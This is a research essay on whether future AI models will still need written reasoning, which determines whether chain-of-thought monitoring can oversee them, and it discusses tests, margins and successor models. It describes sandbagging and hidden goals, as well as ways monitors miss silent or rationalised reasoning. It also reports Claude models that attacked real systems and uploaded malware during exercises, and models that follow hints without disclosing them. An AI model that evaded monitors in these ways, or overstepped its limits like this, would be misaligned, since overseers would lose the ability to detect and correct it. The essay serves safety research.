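In an invented example, a task takes 60 serial steps by the best method today's model has learned, and the model can do 10 steps silently. Each new generation of the model needs half as many steps for the task and can silently do 25% more steps than the last.

| Generation | Steps needed | Steps the model can do silently | Steps needed if 25 is a proved minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
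| Today | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| 1 | 30 | 12.5 | 30 |
| 2 | 15 | 15.6 | 25 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 19.5 | 25 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 24.4 | 25 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 30.5 | 25 |

Today the task needs six times as many steps as the model can do silently. That ratio falls to 2.4 in the next generation and 0.96 in the one after, so the model then no longer needs to reason in text to do the task.

Now suppose someone proves that no network of any relevant size can do the task in fewer than 25 steps. Models then need text for the task through the fourth generation, though only just, and stop needing it in the fifth. The proved minimum extends the need for text by three generations here, but not indefinitely, because silent capacity keeps growing. If developers also agreed to keep that capacity below 25 steps, models would need text for this task for as long as the agreement held.

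Most of the change comes from compilation. Halving the number of steps the task needs each generation would bring it from 60 steps to below a fixed silent capacity of 10 in three generations. If the task still needed 60 steps, growth in silent capacity would take nine generations to overtake it. A developer who tracked only depth would therefore miss the faster change.

If a generation lasts about a year, depth growth of a quarter per generation is realistic, since Redwood expects about 22% annually. The forecast depends mainly on how quickly training shortens tasks, but nobody has measured that rate, and there is no comparable estimate of it. If each generation removed a tenth of the steps instead of half, the need for text would last until the sixth generation.

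A pass-or-fail test wouldn't give any warning either. Today's model and the next one both fail without text, perhaps both scoring zero, even though the ratio falls from 6 to 2.4 between them, and then the model after that passes.

### Testing every new model

The most obvious remedy is to repeat the test on each new model. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers do this regularly and publish the results in their models' system cards. They also suggest that if monitorability gets worse during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. In the invented example, retesting would catch the change in the second generation, provided the developer ran the test before deploying the model.

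Some of this already happens. One of the four main claims in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 is that the model has limited ability to reason opaquely. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the later Claude Mythos Preview, re-examines opaque reasoning in a separate section.

Schulz explains where such a test fits in a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer first shows that the model lacks dangerous capabilities without its chain of thought, using the usual evaluations with written reasoning blocked. The developer then shows that a monitor would notice any dangerous capability that the chain of thought makes possible. The evidence for the first claim comes from a particular model, so the developer needs new evidence for the next model.

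Retesting gets harder once models are more capable than the people testing them. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but testers may not recognise a good strategy that they could not have devised. If a model finds such a strategy without writing out its reasoning, they might record a failure and wrongly conclude that the model needs written reasoning.

Sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, causes the same error. If a model deliberately fails when it has to answer immediately, it will seem to depend on its chain of thought. Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) argued that deception was very unlikely to have distorted its tests of Claude Opus 4's ability to carry out sabotage. One reason was that the tests monitored the model's reasoning, so the model would have had to work out silently that it was being tested and should deceive the testers.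 That argument doesn't apply to a test that forbids written reasoning, because there is no reasoning to monitor.

### Training the model to answer at once

Testers can also train a copy of the model to do the task without writing out its reasoning before they conclude that it can't. Schulz suggests training it to use filler tokens, which provide room for more parallel computation. If the task still seems to need text, testers can collect the answers that the model reaches with a chain of thought and train the copy on only the questions and answers. If the copy can't learn the task this way, that is better evidence that the task needs text.

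This is a much tougher test than changing the prompt, and it gives some idea of what a successor might learn. But the result can depend on how the testers train the model. Deng and colleagues' network learned nine-digit multiplication only when they removed the written steps gradually, so testers who trained it on questions and answers alone would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't learn the task. Testers should at least also try gradual removal. Even then, a failure shows only that the methods they tried did not work within their budget.

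Training makes sandbagging harder. In reinforcement learning, a model may be able to avoid improving by never trying the behaviour that would earn a reward. It can't do this in supervised training, because the correct answers come from the training data. Schulz hypothesises that current reasoning models can't hide their abilities from supervised training, but according to the paper, researchers still need to test this.

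For tasks beyond human ability, testers also need a source of correct answers. The model can produce them with its chain of thought, but if it underperforms there too, the testers will be training the copy on bad answers. Anthropic's pilot report points out that underperforming would have a downside for the model, because people give less work and less access to a system that seems unreliable.

### Questions of adjustable length

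A better test would show how close a model is to managing without text. Testers can measure this with families of questions, such as following shuffled cups, whose serial length they can increase until the model fails. A program can generate both the questions and the answers, so the testers don't need to be able to solve them. This makes such families especially useful for testing models more capable than the testers.

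Measuring several models also produces a trend, but extrapolating it can be badly misleading. In the *Ceiling of a Task* experiments, each doubling of the layers multiplied the number of shuffles a network could follow by almost four. If that continued, a 100-layer network would manage about 13,000 shuffles. The pairing method would allow 2^50, nearly a hundred billion times as many. The trend reflects only what training has found so far, so the next generation of models could exceed it by finding a better method.

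We also don't know how to convert steps in one family of tasks into steps in another. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* tested 13 models that can run with or without written reasoning. Reasoning helped 12 of them keep track of a changing state, but its median effect on counting was zero. Since the results differ this much between two simple tasks, a developer can't use either one to work out how many steps of a cyberattack the model could plan without written reasoning. To measure that, someone would have to build a family of attack-planning tasks with adjustable length and show that the longer versions can't be done in parallel.

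A model could still sandbag by failing every question above a certain length. This is harder to do convincingly than failing a single test, because its accuracy has to fall believably across many runs. Testers could compare the pattern with results from similar models. On multiple-choice questions, a model that always avoided the correct answer would also reveal the sandbagging by scoring below chance, though one that guessed at random would not.

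### How large a margin?

Suppose a developer wants to claim that the next model will still need text for a certain task. It could require that the task need several times as many steps as the present model can do silently. Part of this margin has to cover errors in measurement. In the counting experiments, two measurements of the same model could differ by 20 to 30%. The change in prompt that helped Opus 4.6 was worth another 38%. Allowing for both and for one generation of progress at the invented rate gives

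1.3 × 1.38 × 2.5 ≈ 4.5

The invented task, with a ratio of six, passes this test for one generation but fails it for two, which would require a ratio of about 11.

But the calculation assumes that methods improve steadily. For 64 shuffles, switching from the obvious method to pairing cuts the serial steps from 63 to 6, which would use up the margin for one generation twice over. Margins protect well against noise and gradual progress, but much less against a person or training run finding a better representation of the problem.

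They offer little protection against sandbagging either, since a model that hides its abilities could hide far more than 30% of them. The alternative is to use the architecture's depth instead of the model's performance. Sheffield and colleagues propose that companies publish this figure, which a model can't lower by answering badly. However, it is an upper limit on what any network of that design could do, which may be vastly more than the model has learned to do. A task would need an enormous number of steps to exceed that limit by a wide margin.

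### Conclusions that expire

A developer can also state in advance when its conclusion stops applying. Anthropic's pilot report lists circumstances that would cast doubt on its findings about Opus 4. One is a new model whose reasoning has improved at least as much as that of leading models did in three months of early 2025. Others are five times as much reinforcement learning, gains equivalent to five times the computing power, and a new mechanism that moves much more of the reasoning out of readable text.

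These conditions mattered as soon as Anthropic finalised the report in October 2025, when it found that the conclusions covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. The report on Opus 4.6 uses nearly the same conditions, with that model as the new baseline. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

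One of its conclusions has already changed. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its broad estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. This estimate covers much more than silent reasoning, but the change shows that a fixed expiry date isn't enough, because new evidence can undermine a conclusion long before then.

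A fixed date also assumes a steady pace, but a developer might train two generations of models in a year. Conditions tied to training are better for this reason, and also because a developer knows how much reinforcement learning it has done even if the model is hiding its abilities. It may not notice that the model's reasoning has improved by three months' worth. Anthropic does include a warning sign for sandbagging, which is that performance on risky tasks peaks early in training and then slowly declines for no clear reason.

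Expiry also limits how long people rely on a flawed argument. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 and thought it generally represented the evidence clearly, but had concerns about the strength of the reasoning and analysis in multiple places.

### How far a claim about successors can go

Sceptics can argue that measurements of current models support claims only about those models. Dhoot makes this point about necessity, writing that "a claim about current models is not a guarantee". The evidence about Opus 4 shows how easily such claims can depend on a model's limits. METR reviewed the pilot report, and its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory do significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not make obvious. METR thought this unlikely because of experience with earlier models and because Opus 4's abilities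 were limited. Neither reason would give much reassurance about a model far more capable than any people had used before.

Anthropic accepts part of this. Its report on Opus 4.6 argues that the model is probably safe partly because it resembles Opus 4.5, which many people had used without seeing serious warning signs. The report warns that this argument won't apply to all future models, because each one would need a similar predecessor that isn't dramatically less capable.

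Repeating the argument for one small step after another doesn't solve the problem, because similarity between neighbouring models doesn't guarantee that a property survives if each generation reduces the margin. In the invented example, each model resembles the one before. The first step leaves a ratio of 2.4, which looks comfortable, but the second step, though no larger, removes the need for text.

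Today's measurements can support a cautious prediction about the next model if its design and training are similar. Developers know a model's depth before they train it, and depth has grown slowly in ordinary transformers. Silent reasoning doesn't always improve between models. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had about the same silent time horizon, whether or not the prompt repeated the problem. Anthropic's pilot report also argues that gradual progress makes sandbagging less plausible, because models would have had to go quickly from being truly unreliable to being both reliable and able to fake unreliability. These arguments would have been less useful for predicting Astra, which does far more tasks without written reasoning than OpenAI's earlier models.

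Dhoot makes a more durable argument, which is that developers will keep giving models tasks at the limit of their ability, especially in AI research, and that this limit rises as the models improve. A future system that can do 60 steps without writing may be able to do 6,000 with it, so it would still have to write during its hardest work. If using dangerous abilities also requires work at that limit, models will leave written reasoning when they use them, however capable they become. But the argument doesn't guarantee written reasoning for any particular task, because a cyberattack at the limit for today's models may be routine for later ones.

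For a few tasks, we can make claims that apply even to superhuman models. One example is a time-lock puzzle with a 600-digit modulus and 100,000 squarings, which is more than five times the serial depth that Redwood found in any open model that reasons in text. If there is no shortcut, no network as shallow as those models can solve a new puzzle of this kind in one forward pass without the factors, however intelligent it is. That assumption is unproved, but cryptographers have tested it for decades, and the claim doesn't depend on any model having failed. Nobody has a comparable minimum serial depth for planning a cyberattack, so present measurements can at most support a prediction about the next model, and only if its depth and training stay close to those of the models tested.

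## Whether dangerous tasks would still require written reasoning

No one knows the minimum number of serial steps that serious harms require, so the case for relying on written reasoning needs another reason to expect dangerous tasks to stay hard. Korbak and colleagues point to the need to plan ahead and avoid detection, and Anthropic relies on a similar premise in its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. If a topic is missing from the model's written reasoning, Anthropic expects the model to reason about it serially only as far as one forward pass allows. But Anthropic admits it has no broad tests of which dangerous tasks its models can do without written reasoning, and that some, such as subtly underperforming on purpose, may need few serial steps.

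A system that has compiled much of the reasoning today's models write out might still find dangerous tasks hard, because people will give it harder work, it will encounter facts it could not have learned in advance, its opponents will improve too, and training does not reward it for planning harm.

### Work at the edge of a model's ability

Security tests give some support to Dhoot and colleagues' argument that models will keep working at the limit of their ability. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that newer models gain more than older ones from being able to write more tokens, and that they solve some of the harder tasks only late in long runs. So models working near their limit still use a lot of text.

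But the limit rises with newer models, while the difficulty of a particular attack doesn't change. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. By May, according to UK AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview was completing the same attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. Open models are following. In July, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months before it.

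Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) describe a similar change at the research organisation RAND in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. In an earlier study, people struggled with a set of hacking challenges even with help from AI, and almost never solved the harder ones. The researchers gave the same challenges to newer AI agents, which solved every one in under an hour.

Harder tasks remain. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on attacks against real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the challenges labelled easy and from 17% to 39% on those labelled hard, but neither model solved any of the "elite" ones. The easier attacks were quickly becoming routine, but someone who looked only at the elite challenges would conclude that attacks are still at the edge of what models can do.

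These results don't show that models can carry out the attacks without written reasoning. A model becomes able to carry out an attack with unlimited written reasoning before it can do so without any. Monitoring is most useful between those two points, and nobody knows how long that period lasts. Ward, Gould and colleagues project in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, if trends continue, models could do 25 minutes' worth of reasoning without writing by 2030. They warn that monitoring might become substantially less effective even if architectures stay the same.

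The edge-of-ability argument therefore applies to harms that get harder as models improve, such as corrupting the most advanced research a model is doing. It gives little reason to think that harms of fixed difficulty will still require written reasoning. For example, a hospital that runs ten-year-old software doesn't become harder to attack when the attacker becomes capable of frontier research.

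### Facts that nobody could store in advance

A model can't memorise a complete plan for attacking a company if the plan depends on what it will find inside. It has to make some decisions after it gets in, and those decisions might need written reasoning.

Some real attacks fit this description. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and the models reasoned in text between actions. Training could not have stored the exact sequence of actions in the most serious case. After several setbacks, Claude Mythos 5 managed to register an account on a public repository and uploaded malicious software to it. It later used credentials leaked by one of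 the 15 systems that had installed the software.

But a solver with a good general method doesn't need to store the sequence. Someone who knows the factors of a time-lock puzzle's modulus can quickly solve a new puzzle with the same modulus, and the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues chose good moves in positions it had never seen. The invented task from the previous section needs 60 steps, and the model can do ten silently. If practice compiled everything except ten steps for dealing with new facts, the model could already do the task without text.

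Whether a new fact calls for written reasoning depends largely on how much it changes the method. A machine's name may only fill a blank in a familiar plan, but evidence that the plan rests on a false assumption could force the model to start again. The models in Anthropic's incidents met such evidence, because they were attacking real systems in what was supposed to be a closed exercise. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It wrongly decided that it was using a complete replica, but later realised its mistake and stopped.

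Claude Opus 4.7 reasoned much less about this. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its systems were reachable and its name matched the fictional target's. The model almost never questioned that assumption. One model can therefore reason for pages about an unfamiliar fact while another makes a quick assumption, even when the fact should change the whole plan.

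### Opponents who also improve

While models compile today's attacks, defenders can repair flaws, change their systems and use AI models of their own. OpenAI builds this into its definition of "Critical" ability in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Hardened targets become harder to attack as defenders improve, so an attack that meets this standard today may not meet it in a few years.

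The invented task shows how fast defences would have to improve. As before, in each generation better methods halve the number of steps the task needs, and the number of steps the model can do silently grows by a quarter. Suppose each improvement in defences doubles the steps an attacker needs.

| Generation | Steps the model can do silently | Steps needed if defences never change | If they improve every second generation | If they improve every generation |
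|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 60 |

If defences improve every second generation, dangerous tasks will require written reasoning for only one generation longer. If defences improve every generation, they cancel out compilation, and only growth in how much reasoning models can do without writing can end the need for written reasoning.

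This assumes that better defences add serial work, but many mainly add work that an attacker can do in parallel, such as checking a longer list of possibilities. A long contest also doesn't necessarily require long reasoning, because a model can choose each action afresh from the results of the last one, just as a chess player with a tablebase can look up each move of a long endgame.

But if one alarm is enough to get a model shut down, it can't safely try something and see what happens. Before acting, it has to consider the defender's likely responses and its own replies to them. Search of this kind helped the best chess networks a great deal, even though they had learned to play very well without it. Secret attacks on alert and frequently updated defences are therefore the best candidates for harms that will keep requiring written reasoning.

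Many targets are not like that. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the simulated company network had no active defences. The planning needed also depends on the victim's precautions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objects that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of sabotaging safety research or corrupting training data. METR thinks models at the time could conceivably have carried out such sabotage if the company took no precautions at all.

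### Harm that training does not reward

People and networks develop automatic skills through repeated practice with consistent feedback. Developers reward models for code that works and answers that are correct, and they try not to reward deception or sabotage. If models never practise planning harm, they may still have to plan it slowly, in text, long after their ordinary work has become automatic.

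The main difficulty is that a harmful plan can consist largely of ordinary work. The Decoder reports that, according to UK AISI, skill at cyberattacks increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy rather than from training aimed at attacks. This makes sense because a programmer who gets better at finding and fixing flaws also learns something about how to exploit them.

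The study of people learning Lisp found that transfer has limits, so a model might be good at finding flaws in software and still need to reason carefully about how to exploit them. But the part of a task that is specific to harm can be tiny. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later decisions. Mislabelling a transcript takes the same skill as labelling it correctly, so the only extra step is deciding to do it.

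A model can also cause harm without planning to. In the incidents it examined, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise. The models were trying to attack a target because that was the task, but they misjudged what they were allowed to attack.

Anthropic argued in its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 that hiding bad intentions might take more thought. METR replied that it may not require planning. A model could leave misaligned goals out of its written reasoning intuitively, or reinforcement learning could teach it to, especially since training had put some limited pressure on what Opus 4 wrote in its chain of thought. METR also thought the model might learn to recognise tests without reasoning about them. Anthropic's evidence concerned complex tasks, but hiding goals and recognising tests may be simple ones.

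METR suggests that developers could make harmful planning harder by removing discussions of scheming strategies from training data. A model would then have to rediscover these strategies by itself. Removing the discussions reduces K and so raises s, whereas limits on architecture only hold down d. This approach is limited because developers want their models to be good at programming, research and dealing with people, and a saboteur needs these skills too.

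### When only the harmless part needs text

These reasons for expecting written reasoning apply to a task as a whole. Even if the task needs text, the part a monitor is meant to detect may not. Bürger and colleagues sort the possibilities into levels by how much the model needs text to deal with that part. One of their examples is a model that cheats on a programming task.

| Level | What the model needs text for | Example |
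|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The task and the cheat are both easy |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model needs text to discover that it can't solve a hard task honestly, but the cheat itself is simple |
| 2 | Reaching the answer and dealing with the matter being monitored | The idea of cheating influences the reasoning, but no part of the reasoning is specifically about it |
| 3.m | At least m consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to the matter being monitored | The cheat is so complicated that planning it takes m passes |

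The ordinary test of necessity can distinguish Level 0 from the other levels, but it can't show whether the model needs text to plan the cheat or only to attempt the task.

The medical diagnosis task described at the start was Bürger and colleagues' main experiment. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using up to 22 pieces of information about each patient. To measure the influence of one piece, such as the patient's sex, the researchers removed the sentence that mentioned it and compared how often the model still reached the correct diagnosis. They then calculated

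minimum share influenced = (accuracy with the information − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the information

Suppose the model diagnoses a patient correctly in 50% of its attempts when the record gives the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't. Then the patient's sex must have influenced at least (50 − 40)/50, or 20%, of the correct answers in the first case. The share could be higher, because the model may also have used the patient's sex when it could have succeeded without it.

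The researchers generated up to 2,000 chains of thought for each version of a record. When the model needed its chain, the calculation gave the 19% already mentioned for sex and at least 24% for the entry "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone). The chains almost never used either as a reason. A second AI model checked this and did not count chains that merely repeated the entry while summarising the record. Sex and age had a similar unmentioned influence in a second set of cases involving 48 diseases.

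Most of the influence of the patient's sex and the thyroxine entry must have come while the model was writing its reasoning, which makes this at least Level 2. The simplest explanation, Level 1, would be that the model used text for the difficult calculations and then accounted for the patient's sex in a single pass at the end. To test this, the researchers took chains written without the information and found the point at which the model had settled on an answer. They then put the information back into the record, kept the chain and its stored internal numbers fixed, and asked for the answer at that point. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

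Bürger and colleagues don't know how that happened. The information might have slightly influenced many steps, or the model might have applied different normal ranges for men and women without saying so. The model might also have reasoned about the information internally. Their experiments covered only harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, so they can't show how often this happens with dangerous behaviour in leading models.

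The Mythos 5 incident looks similar. The model wrote a great deal about its attack and repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing with its task. This bias shaped the most important judgement in the attack, but the model wrote as if that judgement were an ordinary conclusion from the evidence. New monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident, because they also accepted the reasoning. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block a model while it works, reliably caught this sort of behaviour.

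### Long stretches of reasoning about one thing

Bürger and colleagues conjecture that monitoring will work at Level 3.m if m is large enough, because a model that has to devote many consecutive passes to one matter should leave signs of it in the text. The conjecture assumes that developers have not trained the model against a monitor, that the model lacks strong control over what its chain of thought looks like, and that its reasoning is legible. The second condition may already be getting harder to meet, since OpenAI found a sharp rise in this kind of control in Astra.

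Experiments with hints provide some evidence for the conjecture. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran them first, and Dhoot and colleagues repeated them on 11 models. The models answered difficult science questions, each with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Some hints stated the answer, while others required the model to solve a puzzle to find it. Every model followed the simple hints to some extent, often without mentioning them. With GPT-5.5, unmentioned hints raised the rate of wrong answers by 38 percentage points when the hints were simple, but by only five when they required a puzzle. Bürger and colleagues think it very likely that the original puzzle experiment was at Level 3.m. However, the results can't show whether models ignored the puzzles because they couldn't solve them silently or because reasoning in text made them less willing to follow a bad hint.

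Compilation reduces m. If a task takes s sequential steps and the model can do ten steps per pass, the model needs at least s/10 passes. In another hypothetical example, the model's overall work gets harder from one generation to the next, while the harmful part becomes routine.

| Model | Steps in the whole task | Passes for the whole task | Steps in the harmful part | Passes for the harmful part |
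|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 2,000 | 200 | 600 | 60 |
| A later one | 6,000 | 600 | 60 | 6 |
| A still later one | 20,000 | 2,000 | 8 | 1 |

The last model depends on its chain of thought more than the earlier ones do, so an ordinary necessity test would give a reassuring result. But the part of the task that matters to a monitor now takes one pass, down from 60. Nobody knows how large m has to be, so it is unclear whether the model with six passes would still reveal that part in its chain of thought. This also weakens the argument that models will always work at the limit of their ability, because the legitimate part of the task may be the only part that reaches that limit.

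Anthropic has seen a small change in this direction, though not necessarily for this reason. One of its tests gives a model an ordinary task and a secret side task. When writing long chains of thought, earlier models almost never completed the side task unnoticed, but Mythos Preview did about 3.8% of the time. Anthropic treats silent reasoning and keeping a secret while writing as different skills, but it doesn't try to separate them here.

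Once the harmful part fits into one pass, a monitor has to rely on the model mentioning things it doesn't need to write down. Models currently do this often. In every puzzle family that Dhoot and colleagues tested, models followed a hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time, even on puzzles they could solve silently. Opus 4.8 still followed many of the hints but almost always disclosed this.

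Training can change this habit without making a model deeper or more knowledgeable. Dhoot and colleagues studied OLMo-3 at several stages of training. After learning from example responses, it often worked out the correct answer, noticed that the hint disagreed, and openly adopted the hinted answer. After later training on preferences between responses, it followed fewer hints, but when it did, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present that answer as its own.
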